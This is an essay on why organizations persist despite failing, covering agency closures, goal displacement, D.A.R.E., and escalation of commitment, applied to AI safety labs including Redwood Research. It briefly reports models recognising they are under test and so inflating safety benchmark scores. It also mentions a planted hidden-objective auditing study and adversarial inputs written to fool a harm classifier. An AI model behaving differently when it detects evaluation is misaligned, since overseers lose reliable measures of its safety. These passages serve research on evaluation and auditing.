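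Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it and all its functions had disappeared, or if its name, location and functions had all changed while its staff and some of its work continued. The National Biological Service counts as terminated, although most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey in 1995. By contrast, only eight of the 74 independent agencies that ended in the 2016 study had merged, been replaced or otherwise changed form.

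Lewis also left out research institutions, such as the National Institute of Mental Health. His 59% is therefore good evidence that public bodies in general do not last forever, but it provides little direct evidence about a body like Britain's AI Security Institute.

The US Bureau of Mines is a closer comparison, because the government set it up in the early twentieth century to make mining safer and it ran safety research for decades. In 1973 it lost mine inspection, a large part of its founding rationale, to a new agency, but it survived for another 22 years. Then a new Republican majority in Congress cut off its funding, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months. Much of its safety research continued under other federal agencies.

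Politics was one of the main predictors of an agency's end in Lewis's data, along with war and whether the agency was designed to be temporary. The risk was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was more than three times as high when one party had controlled both the White House and Congress at that time and the other party now controlled both. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. But Democrats controlled both the White House and Congress for 83% of the New Deal closures, so a change of party can't explain most of them.

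In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that an agency's risk of termination does not simply fall with age, contrary to an older view. This fits their argument that politicians end an agency only after learning about it. The evidence on size is mixed. In the 2016 study, agencies with budgets in the smallest quarter had about three times the risk of the rest, while Lewis found no clear effect of budget size.

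### How often nonprofits close

Nobody has a complete record of nonprofit closures in the United States. Researchers usually assume that a nonprofit has closed when its tax filings stop, but this can be badly wrong for small organizations. In *Life, Death, and Zombies*, Searing (2020) checked this assumption by interviewing current or former leaders of eight small mental health nonprofits in New York State, four of which appeared open from their records and four closed.

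Only one of the four organizations that looked dead had simply closed. Another was still operating. A third had disbanded, and most of its people had started a similar organization, which Searing calls reincarnation. The fourth, which Searing calls a zombie, had never formally closed but no longer tried to pursue its mission. Among the four that looked alive, one had lost its tax-exempt status and later regained it. These cases show how records can mislead, but only eight of the twenty organizations Searing approached took part, so they can't establish how often this happens.

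Mark Hager had encountered the same problem in a larger study of nonprofits in the Minneapolis area. Seventy-three organizations dropped out of the group, but only 37 had closed outright. Searing reports that Hager tested eight explanations for those closures and found the strongest support for two, that the organizations were young or small and that their surroundings offered too few resources. New organizations must work out their routines by trial and error, and they have fewer allies and fewer established sources of income.

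Hager also found some support for the explanation that organizations close because they have finished their work. Hernandez Ortiz (2022), in *Organizational Discontinuity in Nonprofit Organizations*, therefore objects to equating closure with failure. She used tax forms, online records and 36 case studies to examine charities that had reported activity in 2003 but showed no sign of it in 2019. She warns that financial records, which are the easiest to get, lead researchers to explain every closure by money.

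Finances do affect whether an organization survives. In 1991 the economists Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed four warning signs that a nonprofit would struggle after a financial shock: small reserves, few sources of income, low profit margins, and administrative costs too low to cut much further. When Hager tried these measures on arts organizations, they helped predict closure for some kinds but not others. Having few sources of income is the most doubtful of the four signs. A nonprofit that relies on one source is vulnerable if it loses that source, but the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* study of 144 large nonprofits found that many had grown large by specializing in one.

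None of these warning signs measures whether the organization does any good. A laboratory with two years of reserves and five funders is financially safe whether or not its method works. Searing did ask about relations with clients, and the nonprofit with the most satisfied clients was the one that had closed completely. One case proves little, but a baker would expect satisfied customers to help keep the business open.

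### Why the closure rate does not answer the question

To measure how often failing organizations last, a study would have to identify the failing ones and count how many close. None of the four agency studies did this. Suppose that 60 of 100 organizations close within fifty years, and that 50 of the 100 were failing. The closures could include all 50 failing organizations or as few as 10, so the share of failing organizations that survive could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

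Lewis studied politics instead of performance because politicians disagree about what counts as failure. In the early 1950s, investigators exposed improper influence over loans at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties agreed that there was a problem, but Democrats wanted to reorganize the agency and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

An agency can also make enemies by doing good work. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered some members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and others with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. The Eisenhower administration abolished the bureau and gave its functions to two other agencies. Counting terminations would not distinguish this case from others, although a research body that produces unwelcome findings may be doing its job.

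Programmes are easier to judge than whole organizations, and some have lasted for years after trials found little benefit, as the school drug-education programme D.A.R.E. did. But people remember such cases because the programme survived. Few records remain of ineffective programmes that closed after two years, so a collection of famous survivors will make failing programmes seem to last longer than they usually do.

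### The US centre for complementary medicine

The National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health, part of the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health, has spent three decades testing treatments, many of which turned out not to work. Congress created its predecessor, the Office of Alternative Medicine, in 1991 with $2 million. Its main sponsor, Senator Tom Harkin, credited bee pollen with curing his allergies. In 1998 Congress turned the office into a full centre. The centre's budget rose from about $50 million in 1999 to over $120 million by 2005 and about $170 million in 2024.

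The centre helped to pay for some large and careful trials. In one, 1,583 people with knee arthritis took glucosamine, chondroitin, both, the painkiller celecoxib or a placebo. After 24 weeks, pain had fallen by at least a fifth for 60% of people on the placebo, 67% on both supplements and 70% on celecoxib. Only the celecoxib result was clearly better than the placebo. The null result for the supplements was informative because the trial could detect the effect of a drug known to work.

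Another trial followed 3,069 older people, most of them without memory problems, for about six years to see whether the herb ginkgo prevented dementia. Dementia developed in 277 people taking ginkgo and 246 taking a placebo. In a trial of 340 people with major depression, the herb St John's wort did no better than a placebo, but neither did sertraline, a standard antidepressant. Like Palmer's stain, the trial might have missed a real effect.

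The most expensive surprise was a positive result for chelation, a treatment that uses infusions to remove metals from the blood. Few cardiologists expected it to help the heart. In a trial of 1,708 heart attack survivors, published in 2013, 26% of those who received chelation had another serious heart problem, had a stroke or died, compared with 30% on a placebo. The benefit seemed greatest in people with diabetes, so researchers repeated the trial in 1,000 diabetic patients. In 2024 they reported that about 36% of both the chelation and placebo groups had one of these outcomes.

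Whether this record makes the centre a permanently failing organization depends on which goal it is judged by. Harkin wanted it to validate alternative treatments, and complained at a Senate hearing in 2009 that it had mostly disproved them. By that standard it was failing. The centre's defenders reply that a null result is useful when people already take the treatment. For example, people who stop buying ginkgo to prevent dementia because of the trial save money. In 2007 about 38% of American adults used complementary medicine, and they spent around $34 billion of their own money on it.

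That is a good defence of testing a popular remedy once. It is weaker for treatments with no plausible way of working, where almost everyone who follows the evidence could have predicted the result. If a treatment has a 2% chance of working before the trial, even a perfect null result only lowers that chance to zero, and it may not persuade users who never relied on trials. Critics also argue that other parts of NIH could test the plausible treatments. The National Institute on Aging, for instance, helped to fund the ginkgo trial. This argument challenges the premise that the centre adds something others would not, however good its trials are.

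From about 2008 the centre put more emphasis on chronic pain, managing symptoms, and how treatments might work in the body. In 2014 Congress took the word "alternative" out of the centre's name. Some later results were more encouraging. In a trial of 66 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, 79% of those who learned tai chi improved noticeably after twelve weeks, compared with 39% of those who had stretching and health classes. But the trial was small, and the patients knew which treatment they were getting.

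Meyer and Zucker's theory explains the centre's survival fairly well. Practitioners, users and sympathetic legislators had reasons to keep it whatever the trials found, and Congress had established it by law, which made it harder to remove. But the centre still did useful work, because it ran trials that could go against its founder's hopes and published the results when they did.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

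The Future of Humanity Institute closed despite having money and an international reputation. Nick Bostrom founded it at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its researchers helped make that risk an academic subject. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded it more than £13 million.

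The institute, part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed growing administrative difficulties within the faculty. It said that from 2020 the faculty had stopped it from raising money and hiring, and that in late 2023 the faculty had decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it does not attribute the closure to a lack of research results or a donor's loss of faith.

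Some of the institute's work had already moved. Its AI governance group became an independent nonprofit in 2021, now called the Centre for the Governance of AI, and other researchers took their projects elsewhere. A count of closures would include the institute but miss most of the work that continued elsewhere. The case also shows a limit of Meyer and Zucker's theory, because the people who depended on the institute had strong reasons to keep it open, but the faculty controlled their contracts.

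## Goal displacement: when the means become the end

Goal displacement occurs when an organization, in practice, pursues the means to its stated goal, or its own survival, instead of the goal itself. An organization can last for decades by doing something well that its founders did not set out to do. Unlike openly adopting a new goal, this shift happens without an announcement, and it can happen even without pressure from funders.

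The sociologist Robert Michels described the process in a 1911 book on socialist parties, long extracts of which appear in *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966). In the early days of German socialism, the party's local agents kept their ordinary jobs and took little or no pay from the party. As the party grew, it needed people who understood law, budgets and parliamentary procedure, so it hired full-time officials. Ordinary members could no longer follow what the officials did and had to make do with summary reports. Officials who held a post for long enough came to regard it as their property. Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* explains that Michels thought the officials had the best intentions. But the party paid their wages, and its survival came to matter more to them than its purpose.

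But Michels may have misjudged this party. He assumed that the workers wanted a revolution and that their leaders had betrayed them. Drochon points out that when the leaders turned from revolution to better living conditions, they were doing what most members wanted. Anyone who says that an organization has displaced its goal therefore has to show whose goal it was.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, found the same process in government offices. In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), he argued that an office can be reliable only if its staff feel strongly about following the rules. Managers therefore encourage more devotion than the work strictly needs, as an engineer designs a bridge to hold more than its expected load. The staff then come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them in cases the rule-makers never imagined. Merton's example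 was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his required five years of residence, even though he spent it on an American ship and at an American base.

Merton thought self-interest was too easy an explanation for such behaviour. Officials also take pride in their craft, as he noted even pickpockets do. Similarly, a researcher who has spent six years mastering a difficult method can come to see skilled use of it as good work, whatever the results.

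In *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, Warner and Havens (1968) argued that intangible goals are the easiest to displace. If a construction company produces paperwork instead of a bridge, people will soon notice that there is no bridge. There is no such check on the goal of "making advanced AI safe", and competent researchers can disagree for years about whether a result contributed to it.

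### How a stand-in takes over

Goal displacement often begins with a sensible decision. Suppose a laboratory wants to make AI systems honest. The director cannot quantify honesty for the board, so the annual report gives the number of papers the team has published on it. This is a useful measure at first, because the researchers write a paper only when they have found something.

The funder renews the grant on the strength of the papers, and the director promotes the people who wrote the most. A researcher can spend a year on an experiment that might show the laboratory's method failing on new models, or on four papers applying the method to old ones. The four papers are more likely to bring a promotion. The founders remember why they started counting papers, but they leave or get busy. Journal reviewers check whether each paper is correct and new, but nobody has asked them to check whether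 it makes any AI system more honest.

Rewards cause much of the goal displacement. Kerr (1975) collected cases in which people hope for one thing and reward another. For example, most American soldiers in the Second World War could go home only when the war was over, so they had a personal reason to want it won. In Vietnam, they went home after a fixed tour of duty whether or not their side was winning, so they had more reason to avoid risks until then.

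A measure can also change whom an organization helps. An essay in Nonprofit Quarterly describes a Dallas shelter for mentally ill homeless people, where staff spent more than a year helping a former flight attendant towards a home. A funder that counts only successes would count her the same as a student who needed a few weeks of help. The shelter could then improve its figures by taking in more people like the student and fewer like her.

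Research fields can displace their goals even when no manager or funder sets a target. *Organizational theory development* argues that this happened in the study of organizations. In the 1960s and 1970s, scholars mainly wanted to agree on which theories were valid, and new theories, replication and standard measures were means to that end. Thirty years later, producing new theories had become the main aim.

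An organization that uses a proxy for its goal displaces the goal only if it keeps pursuing the proxy after the two diverge. Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose the goal when it made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it could have kept improving their reconstruction scores.

### D.A.R.E.

The Los Angeles police and school district started D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) in 1983. Uniformed officers gave a series of lessons, usually to children in their last years of elementary school. The designers reasoned that children would be less likely to take drugs if they knew more about them, had higher self-esteem and had practised saying no. Knowledge, self-esteem and social skills were therefore stand-ins for the real aim of reducing drug use. By the mid-1990s about half of American school districts had adopted the programme.

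In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues combined eight evaluations that compared D.A.R.E. pupils with others. They measured each effect as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among pupils. The effect was 0.42 on knowledge about drugs, 0.19 on social skills, 0.11 on attitudes to drugs and 0.06 on drug use. An effect of 0.42 means that the average D.A.R.E. pupil knew more than about 66% of the comparison group. An effect of 0.06 means that the average pupil did better than about 52% of them, where 50% would mean no effect. The lessons taught children about drugs but hardly changed their drug use.

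Most of these evaluations tested pupils soon after the lessons, at an age when few children use drugs, so there was little use to prevent. But more interactive programmes, which gave pupils more practice and discussion, had an average effect on drug use of 0.18. In a longer study, Donald Lynam and colleagues followed up about 1,000 people at the age of 20 and found that D.A.R.E. had no lasting benefit. In 2004 Steven West and Keri O'Neal combined eleven studies of D.A.R.E. and found an average effect of 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.08. Even the top of that range is less than half the average effect of the interactive programmes.

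Schools kept D.A.R.E. anyway, and Sarah Birkeland, Erin Murphy-Graham and Carol Weiss examined why in *Good Reasons for Ignoring Good Evaluation* (2005). School and police officials told them that nobody should expect a few lessons to prevent drug use years later. The officials valued the relationships the programme built among police officers, children, schools and families, and they trusted what they had seen in the classroom more than the evaluations. Federal money also helped, because in 1990 Congress reserved part of its drug-education funding for programmes like D.A.R.E., whether or not they worked.

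A town could reasonably pay for good relations with the police. But Ennett and colleagues also found that D.A.R.E. had an effect of only 0.13 on pupils' attitudes to the police. That figure leaves out relations between police chiefs, head teachers and parents, so the officials could still be right. But it suggests that they should have tested this benefit too, and compared D.A.R.E. with cheaper ways to get it, such as having officers coach a school team. Meanwhile, parents still heard that the programme kept children off drugs.

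D.A.R.E. responded to the evidence, but slowly. In the early 2000s it worked with researchers at the University of Akron on a new curriculum for older pupils, and a foundation paid for a randomized trial in 83 groups of schools. The results, published in 2009, were worse than before. Pupils who took the course drank and smoked more than those who did not. The only pupils who benefited were those already using marijuana when the course began.

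The organization then replaced that curriculum with *keepin' it REAL*, which had done modestly well in a trial in Phoenix middle schools. But teachers had taught the lessons in Phoenix, and many of the pupils were Mexican American. A 2017 review by Theodore Caputi and Thomas McLellan concluded that this was too little evidence for a national programme, especially for the new version aimed at younger children. A 2023 evaluation of that version, as taught by police officers, did find that fewer pupils had started drinking or vaping, though the pupils were still well below the ages at which drug use is most common.

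Bad results twice helped to change what D.A.R.E. taught, so this is not the complete displacement that Michels described. But police officers taught every version, even though putting them in the classroom was originally just one way to deliver the lessons.

### Stand-ins in AI safety

AI safety organizations rely on proxy measures even more than drug educators do, because researchers can at least ask former students at age 20 whether they use drugs.

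| Stand-in | Why it might track safety | How it can rise without making anything safer |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Researchers publish what they find | Authors split one result into several papers or relabel other work as safety |
| Benchmark scores | A safer model should do better | Models become more capable in general or recognise the test |
| People trained | The field needs skilled researchers | Programmes admit people who would have entered the field anyway |
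| Staff numbers | More people can try more ideas | Managers hire to spend a grant |
| Access to companies | Outsiders can test unreleased models | Evaluators avoid findings that might cost them access |

Even counting safety papers is difficult. Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This method is reasonable for a large collection, but authors may raise the count by adding the right words to their abstracts without changing their research. The people best placed to object may be outside the field, and 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations in the same study were with other safety specialists.

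Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, have had the closest scrutiny. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the main pattern in its results on tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, 0% would mean they were unrelated, and a negative figure would mean more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

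| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
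| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability, so a company could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. They called this safetywashing. They thought researchers seeking grants had a similar incentive, and that people often accept a paper as safety research just because a safety team wrote it.

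When a safety benchmark correlates highly with general capabilities, its scores would probably have risen without any safety research. The benchmark still has value, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful. But a higher score does not show that a safety team contributed anything others would not have.

The study covered only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to over 60%, though correlations above 80% are high even after allowing for chance. Some of the benchmarks also look worse in the study than in their intended use. For example, researchers who study how to supervise AI can use QuALITY to compare two methods on the same model, so general capability can't explain the difference in results. Ren and colleagues replied that people ignore such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. They noted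 that Google DeepMind had reported one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's makers had included that part only for comparison. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had helped to make some of the benchmarks, so they were partly evaluating their own work. But their director, Dan Hendrycks, had also led the work on ETHICS, which did badly in the study.

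Later work has mostly supported their concern. MASK, a 2025 benchmark from some of the same researchers, checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Capability can now also raise safety scores by helping models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognise that they are being tested, which the 2024 study did not consider.

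### A training programme whose graduates join AI companies

Suppose a nonprofit trains people to do safety research, and three years later 60 of its 100 graduates work at leading AI companies. The nonprofit may count this as a success because safety teams at these companies can study the newest models and influence their release, but the same figure is consistent with a critic's view that the nonprofit is a free recruitment service for the companies that create the danger.

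Michels recorded similar figures for a school that German socialists opened in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got jobs with the party or the unions as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual work. More than half of those not already employed by the movement therefore found work there. Training programmes today would report that as a success, but Michels thought the school was widening the gap between the leaders and the workers they represented.

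To settle the question, the nonprofit would need to know what its graduates do and what they would have done otherwise. It could estimate the latter by following the 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. For example, 25 of the 60 graduates at companies might work on safety and 35 on other things, while 40 of the rejected applicants also joined companies, 20 of them to work on safety. The programme would then have added about 5 safety researchers and 15 other employees. With groups this small, chance could produce a gap of 5, so the nonprofit would have to track several years of applicants.

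One sign of displacement would be if the nonprofit counted any job at an AI company as a success. Another would be if it preferred applicants whom the companies would have hired anyway, since this raises the placement rate but reduces the difference the training makes. The clearest sign would be if it kept the same target after learning that most of its graduates had moved to product teams.

Job titles alone would not show that the programme had succeeded. Better evidence would be a graduate who built a monitoring system that caught real misbehaviour, or who found a flaw that made the company delay a release, if colleagues from outside the programme could confirm it. Graduates on product teams might also make a company more careful, as some defenders of such programmes hope. But the nonprofit should state that this is a goal before it sees where graduates end up, and then look for decisions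 those graduates changed.

### Whether organizations can do without stand-ins

Managers can fairly object that they have to measure something. Hundreds of studies have found that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with vague ones, although such goals can also lead them to neglect anything the goal leaves out. DKT International's *Charities Need a Bottom Line Too* (2025) argues that charities keep useless projects going because they have no equivalent of profit by which to judge when to stop. On this view, more measurement would cure goal displacement.

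An example from DKT International, which sells contraceptives at low prices, shows why counting output is not enough. If donors keep paying for schoolrooms in Peru, DKT says, builders will keep building them whether or not anyone needs them, and a count of schoolrooms would not show the difference. DKT has a better measure for its own work. It estimates how many years of protection from pregnancy its products provide. Medical research has established how well each product works, so if sales rise, DKT has good reason to think that unwanted pregnancies fall.

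Nobody has established a link like that for safety papers or benchmark scores, so an organization that uses these measures has to keep checking them against something closer to the goal. A laboratory that publishes twenty papers a year could do this inexpensively by picking two at random and having someone else test whether the methods still work on the newest models. If the methods usually fail, the laboratory should stop reporting the number of papers as progress.

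Anthropic researchers tried a more demanding check in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which had less access to the model, failed. An objective that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so this test was also a proxy. But a method can fail such a test, while a laboratory can keep publishing papers whether or not its methods work.

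## Escalation of commitment: why people keep backing a plan they chose

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. A laboratory director may know that the lab's method keeps failing a good test, and respond by giving the method another year. The earlier investment may be money, years of work, or a reputation the director publicly staked on the method.

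Suppose a laboratory has spent $6 million on a method and needs another $1 million to finish the work. Success would be worth $10 million. If the director sees a 20% chance of success, the last $1 million has an expected return of $2 million, so continuing is rational even though the method will probably fail. If new results cut the chance to 5%, the expected return falls to $500,000, and the director should stop. The $6 million should not affect either decision, because the laboratory cannot get it back.

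A director who continues at 5% because stopping would "waste" the $6 million commits the sunk cost fallacy, which is one cause of escalation. A director who has spent almost nothing can also escalate, for example to avoid the embarrassment of dropping a method they recommended to the board. Past spending can also make people stop too soon. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people who had set a budget for a project sometimes quit once they had used it up, even when spending more would have paid off.

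### Staw's experiment and its replications

The psychologist Barry Staw started this line of research in 1976 with an experiment on 240 business students. Each student played a financial manager at a company with falling earnings. Half chose whether the company's consumer products business or its industrial products business should get an extra $10 million for development. The other half read that another manager had already chosen.

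The students saw the results for the next five years. For some, the chosen line had recovered while the other kept losing money, and for the rest it was the other way round. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two lines. The table shows the average amount they gave to the line that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | Chosen line recovered | Chosen line kept losing |
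|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Another manager | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Only the students who had chosen the losing business themselves gave it more than half of the new money. They gave it $3.64 million more than students who saw the same losses after someone else's choice, a difference that the business's need for money cannot explain. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that they wanted to prove their first decision had been right.

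In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies of escalation. It found that people generally put more into a failing project when they had already spent more money or time on it, and when they were responsible for the original decision. But a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if journals tend to reject studies that find no effect.

Direct attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have been less encouraging. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the task to 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, after excluding those who had finished very quickly or very slowly. Participants gave more money to lines that had done well, and whether they had made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's,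 but the replication did not ask participants to justify their first choice in writing, as Staw had asked the responsible students to do. Writing a justification may have tied those students more closely to their choice.

Much earlier, Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, put all participants in the condition where Staw had seen the most escalation, and observed none. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reported partial support for Staw's findings. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without them. The effect of responsibility is probably real in some settings, but much less dependable than Staw's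 $3.64 million gap suggests.

The evidence on sunk costs is also mixed. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people earn a lottery ticket by doing a task, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse ticket. Only about a third of this effect came from people's tendency to value what they already own. Researchers mostly invest mental effort, though, and Bogdanov (2026) notes that a series of direct replications failed to confirm an earlier finding that mental effort creates a sunk cost effect.

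### From students and firms to research institutes

The students in Staw's experiment spent imaginary money and had held their opinions for only a few minutes. Real organizations have more at stake, but it is harder to tell what causes their decisions. Staw and two colleagues followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left. This fits escalation, since the new managers had not approved the loans. But new managers also have a reason to declare losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors.

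Staw and Ha Hoang found a similar pattern in professional basketball, where teams gave early draft picks more playing time than their performance seemed to justify. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber re-examined the question with better controls and found that the effect was smaller but did not disappear.

Escalation should be worse in research than in bank lending in some ways, because a research director can dispute for years whether a method has failed, while a bank eventually learns whether a borrower has repaid. The director may also have spent a decade learning the method and would be a beginner at anything else. Other features of research should reduce escalation, since rivals can test a published method and grant renewals force the director to defend the work every few years. Most experiments on escalation involve only one further decision, and studies of repeated decisions disagree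 about whether people keep escalating or start to cut back. This research gives good reason to look for escalation in a safety laboratory, but it does not show how common it is there.

### Belief as well as money

People may keep funding a project because they still believe in it. In Staw's experiment, the students responsible for the first choice had picked the line they thought better, while the others had inherited a choice they might not have made. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that this difference in preference explained the whole effect of responsibility in their two experiments. People who had not made the first choice but favoured the same option reinvested about as much as those who had made it.

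Responsibility can also change how people judge new evidence. Experiments in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) found that people responsible for a failing project judged information about it more favourably than people who were not. A research team may therefore sincerely find a failed experiment less damaging than an outsider would.

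In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter made a stronger claim, that believers whose prediction fails will try harder to convert others. They had placed observers in a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. They reported that the group avoided publicity until the flood failed to come, then began to seek it. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Each new convert would make the failed belief seem more reasonable.

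In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account using newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive. Kelly found that the group had been looking for converts well before the predicted date. After the flood failed to come, Martin recanted, the group broke up and its efforts to recruit ended. The observers had also influenced the group they were studying. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken, whom members took for a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had triggered the climax of the story.

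Given Kelly's evidence, the book can no longer support the claim about recruiting. But the evidence does not show that failed predictions usually end belief, and Martin later led another spiritual group under a different name. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described an American religious group who had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They came out with their faith intact but did not try to convert anyone.

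The laboratory experiments behind dissonance theory have also had problems. In a study published in 2024, researchers at 39 laboratories repeated a classic experiment, this time with almost 4,900 people. Participants who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position. The theory predicts a larger shift among those who felt free to refuse, but the study did not find one.

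It is still plausible that people often keep a belief after it fails and explain away the failure. There is much less reason to think that the failure itself makes them recruit others. An AI safety laboratory that hires twenty people after a bad result may be in denial, but it may also have planned to hire them whatever the result.

### What reduces escalation

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways of getting people to cut back on a losing investment. Three helped: setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, and judging people by how carefully they decided instead of by how things turned out.

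The third idea is attractive for research because a well-planned project can still fail, but later work has cast more direct doubt on it than on the others. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues as a failure. They followed the original materials as closely as possible, did not get the original effects of accountability, and then ran a second experiment with a stronger version. Their study was about accountability, so it leaves open whether minimum targets work.

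Another common piece of advice is to hand the decision to someone who did not start the project. Staw's experiment and the bank study both support this, but the newcomer also has to be independent of both the project and the previous decision-maker. In the 2009 experiments, people who already favoured the project reinvested in it even though they had not started it. *Vicarious entrapment* reports that a new decision-maker who feels a personal connection to the previous one can escalate on that person's behalf. According to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a later test of handing over responsibility had mixed results, and its first experiment found no evidence that the effect was stable over time.

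A laboratory could follow this advice by giving the decision to a researcher who neither chose the method nor admires it. In a small field, that person may be a friend of the team, or may know too little to tell a bad idea from a badly run experiment. A newcomer can also make the opposite mistake and drop a sound project because it was someone else's. The team should therefore still present the evidence and answer questions, even if it does not decide.

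### Redwood Research changes direction twice

Redwood Research dropped each of its first two approaches within about two years of starting it. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who was there from the start, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined around December 2021, discussed what had gone wrong.

The first approach was adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a system fail and researchers then train the system on them. Redwood applied this to its fiction-writing model. The organization built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to block any continuation that described an injury. Contractors tried to write passages that it would misclassify, using a tool that showed which words most affected its output. At first, everyone at Redwood worked on the project.

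The training made the classifier somewhat harder to fool, but in September 2022 the staff wrote that they had fallen well short of their goal. They still found failures in randomly sampled text, where nobody was trying to trick the system. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say the paper had little influence on other researchers, although AI companies later built similar classifiers to protect their chatbots.

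Parts of this history look like escalation. In late 2021 Redwood's leaders decided the project had gone well, a judgment Shlegeris now considers premature. They continued it and added interpretability as a second research direction. The first public account of the results overstated them, and Redwood published a correction after people complained. Shlegeris recalls feeling pressure to "project strength" because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff. That suggests concern for Redwood's reputation, but not necessarily a wish to justify past spending.

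Redwood chose interpretability partly because it seemed promising and partly because Shlegeris was good at inventing mathematical concepts. Shlegeris now thinks this skill was not the most relevant.

The doubts came largely from Redwood's own measurements. Its researchers had developed causal scrubbing, a way to score an explanation of what a neural network does. They swap some of the network's internal activity for activity from another input wherever the explanation implies that this won't change the result, then measure how much worse the network performs. They tested explanations that people had proposed over several years, including some they had believed themselves, and the scores were unimpressive.

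Greenblatt tried to work out how very small language models predict whether "is" or "was" comes next. Greenblatt picked this behaviour because it made a relatively large difference to how well the models predicted text, whereas other researchers often picked behaviour that looked easy to explain. The models relied on many small rules of thumb and adjustments to those rules, and Greenblatt found no simple way to write them all down. Redwood never published most of this work.

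By December 2022 Redwood was running a training programme in interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris walked around the empty classroom wondering whether the approach made sense, and became more sceptical. Redwood's leaders also considered how interpretability might eventually be useful, and for most of these uses they could think of an easier method that did not need detailed explanations of a network.

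Greenblatt remembers that they were already much more pessimistic before the programme began. Redwood was therefore teaching dozens of junior people an approach that its leaders had started to doubt. This may have been escalation, or it may just have been too late to cancel the programme. The participants could also have learned useful skills, even if Redwood was about to stop using them.

Redwood does not fit Staw's account in one respect. The people who dropped interpretability included those who had chosen it, and no new manager had to overrule them. Causal scrubbing may have helped because it produced a number, which was harder to explain away than a general sense of slow progress.

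### What Redwood's leaders would have tested sooner

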